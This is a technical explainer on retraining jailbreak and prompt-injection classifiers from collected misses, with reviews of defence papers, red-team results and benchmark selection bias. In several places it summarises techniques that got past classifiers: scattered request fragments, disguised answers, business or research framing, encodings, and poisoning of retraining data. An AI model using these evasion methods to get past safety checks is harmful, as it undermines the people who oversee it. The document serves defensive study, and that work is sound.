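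Amazon researchers had found the bypass, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The government lifted the controls after about two weeks. By then, Anthropic (2026) had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

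## Retraining the classifier on collected misses

After the email company shares the pattern-C report, its detector still misses about half of the attacks worded like routine requests. The company has to change something to catch more of them, and retraining is only one option.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Text rule that blocks certain words or formats | The attack always contains the same string, and the operator needs protection within hours | Attackers can reword the text |
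| New threshold | The misses score just below the old one | More false alarms, and no help with low-scoring misses |
| Retrieved examples, which the software adds to the classifier's instructions | The classifier is a language model that follows instructions | Longer inputs, and little help with attacks unlike the stored ones |
| Separate specialist classifier | The threat needs its own rules, or the operator can't change the main classifier | A second source of false alarms |
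| Retraining | The classifier gives low scores to a whole pattern of attacks | Slow, and the classifier may get worse at other attacks |

The simpler repairs won't work for Pattern C. The emails share no fixed string for a text rule to match, and 19 of the 21 misses score too low for any tolerable threshold to catch. The detector is a small model that takes no instructions, so it can't use retrieved examples. The remaining options are a specialist or retraining.

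If many of the attacks come from one template, the company can also block that template with a text rule while it retrains the classifier. Speed matters because the classifier misses about nine attacks a day, based on the audit's estimate of 795 in three months.

### From a confirmed miss to a new version

The retraining loop starts with misses confirmed by replay and a second labelling. For pattern C the company has 22, made up of 21 from its test and the invoice email from the audit. Once it trains on the 21, that test can no longer measure the detector fairly, so the company also has to collect new attacks.

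Twenty-two emails are too few to train on, because the detector could memorise them and still miss the next attack with similar wording. The company has a language model write 50 variants of each, which keep the technique but change the sender, the subject, the length and the attacker's goal. Some of the 1,100 variants will no longer be attacks, because the model has dropped the hidden request or turned it into something the policy allows. If that happens to 10% of them and nobody checks the labels first, the company will train its detector to flag 110 harmless emails.

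Each variant also needs a matching harmless message on the same subject and in the same tone, such as a colleague's request for a contract by Friday. Without these harmless messages, the detector might learn that polite requests about invoices are attacks. It would then catch every attack in the new data but also flag much of the company's ordinary mail.

The company mixes the new pairs with the old training data. A model trained only on new examples often gets worse at what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

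Retraining also shifts the classifier's scores, much as the host updates shifted the scores of Shire and Kim's probes, so the old threshold of 0.50 may give a different FPR. The company uses harmless emails it kept out of training to set a new threshold. Then it compares the old and new versions on the same fresh emails and decides whether to release the new one.

### A release decision

Suppose the company forgets to reset the threshold and runs both versions on 200 fresh attacks at 0.50:

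| | New version flags it | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags it | 165 | 5 | 170 |
| Old version misses it | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 183 | 17 | 200 |

The FNR falls from 15% to 8.5%. As with the matched pairs, only the 23 attacks on which the verdicts differ help test whether this could be luck. If neither version were better, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 would happen about 1.1% of the time (exact McNemar test, p ≈ 0.011). The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 11 percentage points.

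The totals of 30 and 17 aren't enough for this test. If the new version had fixed 28 misses and introduced 15, it would also have ended with 17, but p would be about 0.07. The company therefore has to save both versions' verdicts for each email.

A good overall result can also hide a loss. Suppose the fresh attacks have the same mix of patterns as the first test:

| Pattern | Attacks | Old misses | Fixed | Newly missed | New misses |
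|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open command | 100 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B, disguised text | 60 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| C, routine request | 40 | 21 | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 200 | 30 | 18 | 5 | 17 |

Retraining reduced the false negative rate on pattern C from 52.5% to 10%, but the new version misses twice as many pattern-B attacks as the old one. Five pattern-B emails changed result, all from caught to missed. Five changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in 16, so this is only weak evidence of forgetting, but it is enough reason to read those five emails before the release.

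The change in false alarms matters as much. If the FPR has risen from 2% to 3%, the new version will raise 10,000 more false alarms per million harmless emails. The company received about a million emails during its three-month audit, including an estimated 1,995 attacks. The new version would catch another 6.5% of those, or about 130, with 77 extra false alarms for each. The ratio improves if pattern C is more common in live mail than in the test. Pattern C would have to make up 73% of live attacks to explain the audit's FNR of 40%. In that case, the new version would catch about 600 more attacks, with 17 extra false alarms for each.

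The company now resets the threshold so that the new version flags 2% of harmless emails again. Suppose the new version then fixes 16 misses and introduces 7. It now misses 21 attacks, up from 17 before the reset, and p rises to about 0.09. Part of the original gain came from flagging more emails overall.

On these figures, the company shouldn't release the new version yet. It should add more pattern-B attacks to the training data and test the result on a larger fresh set. If an attacker is using pattern C heavily in the meantime, the company could run both versions and flag any email that either one flags. With the new version at 0.50, only 12 of the 200 attacks would get past both, but the FPR would be between 3% and 5%.

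The company can check the FPR before release by running the new version silently on live mail. About 99.8% of that mail is harmless, so the share of emails the new version flags is close to its FPR, and nobody has to label anything.

### Rapid Response: training on one example of each attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test of generating variants from a few observed attacks. They argued that developers were unlikely to build a classifier that resists every jailbreak, and should get better at blocking a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

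Their benchmark covers six attack strategies, including gradual escalation over several messages, encoded requests and harmful requests nested inside another task. For each strategy, they made one set of attacks to learn from, another set of the same kind for testing, and a third set of altered attacks. The altered encoding attacks, for example, used a different code. Llama Guard 2 screened the inputs to the three language models they protected, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

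For every strategy, a language model looked at the observed attacks and wrote 1,000 more in the same style, aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues then gave these variants to five defences:

| Defence | How it uses the variants | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Continues training Llama Guard on attacks and harmless prompts | Best on both the original strategies and the altered attacks |
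| Text rules | A language model writes patterns that match the attacks | Strong on the original strategies, much weaker on altered attacks |
| Small classifier on embeddings | Learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
| Retrieved examples | Shows Llama Guard the five most similar attacks | Held up better than text rules on altered attacks |
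| Added instruction | Appends a defensive text to the user's prompt | Gained little from extra variants |

After one observed example of each strategy, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the altered attacks. Much of this reduction came from training on the variants. Fine-tuning on repeated copies of the observed examples left an average success rate of 12% over both kinds of attack, compared with about 1.3% for the full set of variants. Using a better model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently.

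Peng and colleagues reset the classifier's threshold to keep its original refusal rate, so the gain doesn't come from simply blocking more. The harmless prompts for training and testing all came from WildChat, a collection of chats that Llama Guard had probably never seen. Peng and colleagues caution that some of the good result on harmless prompts may therefore come from adapting to that collection.

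The 99.6% is a fall in successful attacks, not in the FNR. An attack in this benchmark succeeds only if the classifier passes it and the language model then gives a harmful answer, so a missed attack that the model refuses doesn't count. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier can generalise from one encoded request to one in another code. But the altered attacks still belong to the six strategies, so it doesn't test a seventh strategy or an attacker who studies the defence and adapts.

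Peng and colleagues state that their approach assumes someone can recognise a successful attack afterwards, even if nobody could block it at the time. In their experiment, a language model judged whether attacks had succeeded, and its verdict was taken as the truth. An operator has no judge whose verdicts can be taken that way, and attacks that both the classifier and the later check miss are never used for retraining, however fast it is. Peng and colleagues also warn against relying on the method when a single harmful answer could do great damage, because the classifier is repaired only after an attack has first succeeded.

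### AdaptiveGuard: unusual text as the trigger

A year later, *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tried to automate the detection of new attacks, a step that Rapid Response had taken for granted. Its classifier, built on the 137-million-parameter GPT-2, measures how far each prompt lies from the typical safe and unsafe prompts in its training data. If a prompt is farther away than 99% of the training prompts, the software treats it as a possible new attack and updates the classifier.

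On 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the trigger caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%. These figures imply that about 33 of the ordinary prompts (3.5%) also set it off. If one in every thousand live prompts were a jailbreak, only about 3% of the prompts that set off the trigger would be jailbreaks, and the rest would be ordinary prompts that looked odd.

The retraining experiment does not cover this problem, because Yang and colleagues updated the classifier only on jailbreaks that the trigger had correctly identified. They updated it one prompt at a time, and it reached its best detection rate for an attack type after a median of two prompts, although encoded prompts and prompts in Zulu took longer.

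To measure forgetting, they retested the classifier on the 954 ordinary prompts, a mix of safe and unsafe ones. They report F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Updating only a small set of added parameters (a method called LoRA) gave a median F1 of 85%, compared with 80% for updating every parameter. With both methods, the classifier caught a median of 100% of the new attacks, so LoRA is the better choice here.

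They also updated a single classifier on all ten attack types in turn, and it caught every held-out attack. But they tested it on each type right after that round of training, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier still caught the first type after being trained on the tenth.

A more serious gap is that every new example was an attack. A classifier that learned to flag all encoded text, or everything in Zulu, would also score 100%. The ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they are in plain language. An operator with Zulu-speaking customers would need harmless Zulu prompts in both the training data and the test.

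A trigger based on odd-looking text would probably overlook pattern C as well, since those emails get through precisely because they look routine.

### A production classifier over six rounds

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, uses a fuller version of the loop in a commercial product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written by Sangfor staff and academic co-authors, follows a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier through six rounds of retraining between April and June 2026.

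A retraining round can start in two ways. For new jailbreak techniques, the company's security team collects examples from customers, red teams, research papers and forums. For new kinds of harmful content, customers report what got through, and software looks for clusters of at least 30 live conversations that differ in meaning from the training data. In both cases, the security team must confirm the problem and write down the boundary between harmful and harmless content.

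Language models then write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the problem is a new technique, they apply it to both harmful and harmless requests, so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag the technique itself. If the problem is a new topic, every harmless example is on that topic. For gambling, a harmful example might coach someone to bet, while its harmless counterpart discourages betting.

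The deployed classifier helps select the training data. It classifies each new example eight times, and the software keeps every example that the classifier gets wrong at least once or classifies with low confidence. The software also keeps some of the easy examples, with more from the class (harmful or harmless) that the classifier already handles well. In tests on two of the rounds, dropping the easy examples lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points.

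The results for the six rounds are:

| Round | New threat | F1 of the original model | F1 after its own round | F1 after round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| 2 | False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3 | Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| 5 | Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
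| 6 | Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The F1 scores don't show which kind of error retraining reduced. On gambling, the original model missed 57% of harmful texts, and the retrained one missed 1%. On role-play, the original already caught 97% of attacks but flagged 67% of harmless role-play. Retraining reduced that FPR to under 2% and hardly changed the FNR. Readers interested in misses therefore need the FNR and FPR behind any F1.

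Retraining caused little forgetting. Scores on the early threats stayed high, and five of six general benchmarks ended slightly higher than they began, while the sixth fell from 77.0 to 76.8. This is probably because Ming and colleagues train a new model each round on all the data kept from earlier rounds, instead of adjusting the previous model. Training from scratch takes more computing time, but it also makes a bad round easy to undo.

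The release rule allows a classifier to get steadily worse on earlier threats. A new version is released if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and its F1 on each earlier threat is no more than 5 points below the previous version's. A classifier could therefore lose 4 points on the same threat in each of five rounds, 20 in total, and pass every time. That didn't happen here, but comparing each score with the best earlier one would prevent it.

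Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. The count starts when the security team takes up the problem, so it excludes the time before anyone noticed the attack. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The other involved attacks in a language with little training data, and the system failed twice before handing the case to people. It probably failed because the models that write the examples are also weak in such languages.

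Most of these tests use traffic and labels from Sangfor, which sells the product. The classifier also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of published jailbreak techniques that weren't used in its training, which is better evidence. Ming and colleagues have released the test sets, so outsiders can check at least that part.

### Adding a specialist instead of retraining everything

In a system with specialist classifiers, the operator can add one for a new threat without changing the others. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents RouteGuard, which has five small specialists for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, social risks and non-violent misconduct. A router processes each conversation first and selects which specialists should check it.

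RouteGuard has no automatic trigger for retraining. When developers recognise a new area of risk, they train a specialist on examples from that area and then retrain the router on a 20% sample of data from all areas. In a simulation that introduced the five areas one after another, single classifiers got worse at identifying the type of harm as they were trained on each new area, while RouteGuard lost less accuracy.

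This comparison probably favours RouteGuard, because its router saw old examples again at every step, whereas the single classifiers apparently trained only on the new area. Ming and colleagues avoided most forgetting with a single model by keeping the old data, so the old examples may matter more than the specialists.

When all the data was available from the start, RouteGuard had only a small advantage over a single classifier. The largest RouteGuard had an F1 of 91.5% for recognising unsafe conversations, against 91.4% for the best single classifier. It did better at naming the type of harm in conversations from unfamiliar sources. Specialisation helped most with agent safety, where a specialist with 0.6 billion parameters scored 94% and a single classifier of the same size scored 81%. The specialist was slightly worse than the single classifier on non-violent misconduct.

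For the email company, the main risk of this design is the router. If it classifies a conversation as harmless, the system passes it without any specialist checking it. A pattern-C email looks like ordinary business, so the router might pass it without sending it to the new specialist. The company would be safer sending every email to both detectors. Mo and colleagues also note that updating the router requires some data from every area, which an operator that bought its specialists from different vendors may not have.

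### From red-team reports to a redesign

Some of the attacks that Anthropic's classifiers missed pointed to a problem that more training examples couldn't fix. The researchers trained the prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* on synthetic data. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model generated examples of each. Other software translated and paraphrased the examples and added known jailbreak techniques.

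None of the 113 red-team reports contained a universal jailbreak, but the prototype was useless as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. The reports also revealed weaknesses outside the classifier. One apparent universal jailbreak worked only because the software sent up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Many of the more successful attacks exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that scored points but were of little use to an attacker.

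In the next version, Anthropic's researchers addressed the false alarms first. They greatly expanded the list of permitted content, generated more varied training data and reset the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible within fixed limits on false alarms. The new version, which they trained to block information on chemical weapons, raised refusals on live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. With it, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, the red team had never attacked this version, so its resistance to attackers who adapt their methods was still untested.

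The 2026 successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports that further testing found two families of attack that got through. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a harmless-looking text. In the other, the model answers in disguised terms that make sense only next to the question. One of Anthropic's classifiers checked the prompt and the other checked the answer, so neither checked the combination that made the exchange harmful.

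Anthropic addressed disguised answers with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. The researchers found that their standard prompt classifier could already do this, so the fix required a different input but no special training data. Training on more examples of disguised answers would have helped little, because the same answer can be harmless in another conversation.

They then made the system cheaper and had outsiders attack each design. A "high-risk" attack is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

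| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first check | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

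The rates fall steadily, but they are based on very few attacks. If the first two systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the second would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. For the first and last systems, the figure is about 15%. The payments and questions also changed between tests. The case for reading the whole exchange therefore depends more on the explanation of why the old design failed than on these counts.

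The drop in false alarms is much better established. Anthropic ran the final system silently on a month of live traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. The bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the last two systems in the table, but experts outside the programme found some for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Before generating variants, an operator should check what its classifier receives. If a person who saw only the same text couldn't tell that it was harmful, retraining will mostly add false alarms.

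### Shortcuts and poisoned reports

Even with the right input, a classifier may learn a shortcut instead of what its developers intended, such as relying on the word "ignore". That word is common in attacks that tell a model to drop its instructions, but it also appears often in ordinary writing. In a March 2026 release note for CrowdStrike's prompt detector, Lapine writes that the update reduces false alarms on harmless prompts with words like this.

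Retraining makes shortcuts likely because all the new attacks are variants of a few originals. If most of the email company's 22 misses mention invoices, most of the variants will too, and the word "invoice" will separate the new attacks from the old harmless mail almost perfectly. Harmless partners remove that clue because they also mention invoices. The company can then test for other shortcuts with matched pairs of emails it didn't train on. If the detector misses an attack when "invoice" is replaced with "timetable", it has learned to recognize the topic rather than the attack technique.

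Retraining also gives outsiders some influence over the classifier, since many reports come from strangers. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes attacks on this kind of loop. Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to cause many false alarms or misses.

Generating variants makes a bad report more harmful. If one of the company's 22 emails were a planted fake, its 50 variants would make up 4.5% of the new attacks. The company should confirm every report before generating anything from it, limit how many training examples can come from one sender, and record which report each example came from so that it can remove those examples and retrain if a problem appears later. Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm every round partly for this reason, even though it slows them down.

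### Release notes without rates

A company that buys its detector has to rely on what the vendor says about each new version. Lapine's note claims fewer false alarms, better detection of several kinds of disguised attack, and better detection across the supported languages. If the false-alarm rate and the detection rate both improved on the same traffic, the vendor must have done more than move the threshold.

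But the note gives no rates, so customers can't tell whether the detector now catches one more attack in every hundred or one more in every three. The claims also cover only particular kinds of prompt, and the detector could have become worse at others. A useful note would give the FNR and FPR of both versions on the same inputs, the number of inputs, and how many attacks the old version caught that the new one misses.

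Customers can measure these figures for their own traffic by running a saved set of attacks and harmless messages before and after the update. They need to save the old results beforehand, because CrowdStrike applies the new models automatically and customers may be unable to rerun the old ones.

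## Building tests and benchmarks from collected misses

To compare two versions of a detector, whether it trained them itself or bought them, the email company needs a saved set of emails. It now has an archive of confirmed misses, attacks that the detector caught, harmless emails and generated variants. It can build three things from this archive:

| Product | Question | Contents |
|---|---|---|
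| Regression set | Are the old misses still fixed? | Every confirmed miss, plus harmless emails that earlier versions wrongly flagged |
| Held-out set | Does the fix work on new attacks? | Fresh attacks and harmless emails that played no part in training or threshold setting |
| Public benchmark | How do different classifiers compare? | Attacks and harmless texts from several sources, with labels and origins |

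The company trained on its 22 pattern-C misses, so it should expect the new version to flag all of them. A perfect result is weak evidence about new attacks, because a detector that had memorised the 22 emails would get it too. A failure is more informative, since it means an update has undone an earlier fix. The regression set should include the full invoice email as well as its 40-token minimal case. It also includes harmless emails, because without them a version with a far lower threshold would look like the best one yet.

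A held-out set becomes less reliable as it is used. Before deciding on the release, the company read the five pattern-B emails that the new version had newly missed. If it writes training examples that resemble them, it should move those five emails to the regression set and replace them in the held-out set. Using the held-out set to choose between versions also makes it less reliable, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose the company tries 20 versions on 200 attacks, and every version has a true FNR of 10%. If their errors were independent, the version with the fewest misses would miss only about 12 attacks by chance, an apparent FNR of 6%. Real versions tend to miss the same attacks, so the effect is usually smaller, but the company should still measure the chosen version on attacks that it didn't use to make the choice.

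### Keeping variants on one side

Suppose the company shuffles the 1,100 variants of its 22 misses and puts 80% of them in the training set and the rest in the test. Each original then has about 40 variants in training and 10 in the test, so a detector that learned to recognise the 22 originals would score well and might still miss the next attack. The company should instead keep all variants of the same original together, for example by putting the variants of 17 originals in training and those of the other five in the test. The test would then contain 250 emails but only five independent attacks, so fresh attacks would still make a better test.

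Software can find some of the families. In *Gate AI*, a preprint on their own company's detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) describe a method that groups texts whose five-character sequences overlap by about 80% or more, and keeps each group on one side of the split. They use it only as a check, and their headline results come from an ordinary split by row. They warn that the method doesn't link heavily reworded, translated or encoded copies. It would probably also miss variants written by a language model, so the company should record which original each variant came from.

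Besides keeping families together, the company can hold out a whole attack pattern, source or period:

| What the company holds out | What the test measures | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| An attack pattern | Whether the detector catches a technique it never trained on | An attack that combines two patterns |
| A source, such as a tester or a dataset | Whether the detector learned one source's habits | Two sources that copied the same template |
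| Everything after a certain date | Whether the detector catches next month's attacks | An old template that attackers reuse |

Who wrote the test examples can greatly affect how well a classifier performs on them. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had a small team of annotators write posts to train and test a hate-speech classifier. In the second round, the classifier did well when the same annotators had written both the training and the test posts, but its performance dropped substantially when the researchers held out some annotators' posts from training. The researchers then made sure that about half of each test set came from annotators who had written none of the training posts.

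The split by date is usually the most relevant to a release decision, because the detector will face future attacks. Holding out a pattern is a harder test, and a detector that fails it may still be worth releasing.

### A benchmark made of one classifier's misses

If the company published only its own detector's misses, the benchmark would rank classifiers wrongly. Call its detector A, and suppose that two other vendors sell detectors B and C. On the same 200 attacks, A misses 30, B misses 40 and C misses 50. These are their FNRs on four possible benchmarks:

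| Benchmark | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 attacks | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| A's 30 misses | 100% | 40% | 30% |
| B's 40 misses | 30% | 100% | 38% |
| The 58 attacks that A or B missed | 52% | 69% | 34% |

A benchmark built from A's 30 misses gives A an FNR of 100%, and would do the same if A had missed only three attacks in 200. B missed 12 of the 30, so it looks much better than A, although it missed 40 attacks overall. The benchmark leaves out B's other 28 misses because A caught those attacks.

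Combining A's and B's misses ranks those two correctly, because the benchmark includes every attack that either one missed. But C, the worst of the three, now looks like the best, because the benchmark omits the 30 attacks that only C missed. Any detector whose misses weren't used to select the attacks has this advantage.

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) shows this effect in real data. Crowdworkers were paid to write offensive messages that a classifier would pass, the classifier was retrained on them, and the process was repeated. In the third round, a message counted only if it got past both the original classifier and the second retrained version. On the resulting test, the second retrained version has an F1 of 0, while the first retrained version, which was not a target in that round, has 32.1. On the attacks from round one, which had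 targeted neither version, the second scored 79.0 and the first 71.8. Dinan and colleagues say that the zeros are by design, but a reader who looked only at the third-round results would wrongly choose the first retrained version.

Selection can also make model rankings unstable. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) took four public tests of reading and reasoning and removed the examples that a chosen model found easy. It repeated this with 18 different filtering models. Stronger filtering models left harder tests. On one three-way task, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking changed with the choice of filtering model, and a model tended to do especially badly on a test that its own base model had filtered.

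The filtering also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which annotators disagreed. The same thing probably happens in an archive of misses, although the filtered examples didn't come from safety tests. If reviewers wrongly label some harmless emails as attacks, a good detector will pass them, and they will be counted as misses.

### Correcting the selection

The simplest remedy is to include caught attacks. Suppose the company publishes all 58 attacks that A or B missed, plus a random half of the 142 that both caught. Each of those 71 caught attacks stands for two, so it gets a weight of 2. C missed 30 of the 142, so the sample should contain about 15 of its misses:

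estimated FNR of C = (20 + 2 × 15) / 200 = 25%

Applying the weights also restores the correct rates for A and B. The company has to publish the weights with the examples, because someone who counted all 129 attacks equally would get 23% for A, 31% for B and 27% for C, and would wrongly conclude that B was the worst.

A red team doesn't draw its attacks from a fixed pool, so the company can't weight them, but it can keep the testers' failed attempts. In Dinan and colleagues' third round, the second retrained version flagged about 81% of the messages that workers submitted, but the published test contains only the ones that got through. A test with all the attempts would have given that version a recall of around 81% instead of 0. The figure is approximate because nobody had checked that all the flagged messages were offensive.

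Using several target classifiers makes it less likely that the attacks exploit one model's quirks. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, present a web platform where people try to fool models and other people check the results. To avoid relying on one model's quirks, they switched to two target models with different architectures for one task. This reduces the bias against any single model, but it doesn't make the test fair to a model that had no part in the selection, as the example of detector C shows.

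A benchmark also needs harmless texts, and some of them should closely resemble the attacks. Vidgen and colleagues had annotators change hateful posts just enough to make them harmless, for example by replacing the target group with the local council or by quoting the post to criticise it. For injected instructions, Biswas used NotInject, a public set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The results should list the false positive rate on such near-matches separately, because ordinary traffic contains far fewer of them.

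### Ten classifiers on familiar and new prompts

Developers can train on public benchmarks, on purpose or by accident, so a good score may reflect familiarity with the prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with ten open classifiers and 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, including 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research. Young reports that every classifier did substantially worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard, the best overall, got 91.0% of the public prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones.

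Accuracy is misleading here because the two sets contain different proportions of attacks. According to the paper's totals, the public set has 800 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 attacks and 10 harmless prompts. A classifier that passed every prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, even though it treats attacks the same way in both.

The FNRs can be worked out from the published figures. They are ranges because Young doesn't report how many of the ten new harmless prompts each classifier got right:

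| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | FNR, public attacks | FNR, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 91.0% | 33.8% | 9% to 10% | 64% to 71% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | 84.8% | 46.9% | 17% to 18% | 50% to 57% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% | 78% to 79% | 73% to 81% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49% to 51% | 47% to 54% |

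For Qwen3Guard the gap is real and very large. Llama Guard 3 loses 26 points of accuracy, but it misses about the same share of attacks in both sets, so the different mixes of prompts explain the whole drop. Young recommends generalisation as the main measure of a classifier and considers the smaller Granite Guardian the best by that measure. Its gap is small, but it misses about half of the attacks in both sets and flags 34% of harmless prompts, so a small gap is not enough to recommend it.

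The new attacks also have disputable labels. One example from the "boundary" category asks which household chemicals one should never mix. Such questions were apparently labeled as ones to block, since nearly all the errors in that category were counted as false negatives, but many operators would want a classifier to allow that question. Young also wrote the new prompts for this study in styles expected to succeed, which he names as a limitation. The FNRs on the new attacks are therefore a poor estimate of the FNRs in live traffic.

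The classifiers together missed 87% of the business-framed attacks and 74% of the research-framed attacks among the new prompts. On JailbreakBench, a public test with more direct requests, they missed between 8% and 24%, depending on the category. The business category has only 28 prompts, but the result resembles the email company's trouble with routine requests.

Young suggests that some classifiers may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that his results can't prove it. New prompts may instead be a different and harder kind of text.

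### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, measured how unfamiliar data affects classifiers. He trained the classifiers himself, so he knew what was in their training data. They were probes that read a language model's activations. He used 18 public datasets, which contain about 105,000 prompts.

Researchers usually use cross-validation, in which they shuffle all the data, split it into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Fomin compared this with leaving out one whole dataset at a time and testing on it after training on the others. With a Llama model as the host, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, which means the probe ranked a harmless prompt above an attack in 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.4%. Across four host models, holding out whole datasets lowered the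 AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The official test sets that come with some of the datasets didn't reveal the problem, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training data. The probe's AUROC on them was 0.997. On the six datasets that have such a test, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when the probe hadn't been trained on any of that dataset.

The gap may arise because the probes learn to recognise datasets. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so recognising the dataset often reveals whether a prompt is an attack. A separate classifier using the same activations identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time. But the gap was also large on datasets that contain both classes, and the AUROC hardly changed when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets,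 so he doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. He also tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing it.

The pooled AUROC may overstate the loss somewhat. A dataset that contains only attacks has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin combined the scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe scores everything higher than another does, the combined ranking will be worse than either probe's own. He notes that the best threshold varied widely between the probes, so part of the problem may be the threshold rather than the ranking.

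The results behind the average also differ widely. On a held-out dataset of instructions hidden in tool outputs, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks with the Llama model and none with the smallest Qwen model. An operator can't predict how a classifier will do on its own traffic from an average over other people's datasets.

Fomin's probes did much worse on data they hadn't seen, although no held-out prompts had leaked into their training. Qwen3Guard's drop in Young's results is therefore not, by itself, evidence of leakage.

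### Attacks collected in rounds

Around 2019, researchers began building tests by repeatedly attacking and retraining a model. People wrote texts that fooled the current model, the researchers retrained it on those texts, and people then attacked the new version. Supporters hoped these tests would stay difficult as models improved.

In Dinan and colleagues' experiment, workers could earn up to five points by getting offensive messages past the classifier. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The messages also became subtler, with profanity in only 1.2% of the offensive messages from the third round, compared with about 18% of those written without a classifier to beat. When the researchers then let workers write replies within a conversation, the average score rose to 2.89, because some replies are offensive only in context. A classifier's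 gains in one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

Retraining also lowered the classifier's F1 on the original test, from 83.3 to 78.0 after all three rounds. A company that replaced its old test with the newest round would have overlooked this loss.

Vidgen and colleagues ran four rounds and collected about 41,000 posts. The classifier made fewer errors as the project went on, but the two kinds of error changed differently:

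| Round | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 64.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 35.1% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the two middle columns, but only this order is consistent with the total for the first round.) After the second round, all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, and the FNR rose slightly. The classifier had not become worse at detecting hate, since its F1 on the second round's test set rose from 66 for the version attacked in that round to 78 for the last version. The annotators had become better at writing difficult posts, and in the last two rounds they drew on real hateful content. The rate at which people fool a model depends on both the people and the model, so only a fixed test can separate their effects.

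The labels also became less certain. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth. Some of the later "misses" are therefore cases on which reasonable people disagree.

Accuracy on HateCheck, the set of functional tests described earlier, rose from 60% to 95% over the project. This is good evidence of improvement, but HateCheck was not a fully independent test, because annotators in the second round followed a list of known weaknesses similar to those in HateCheck's tests.

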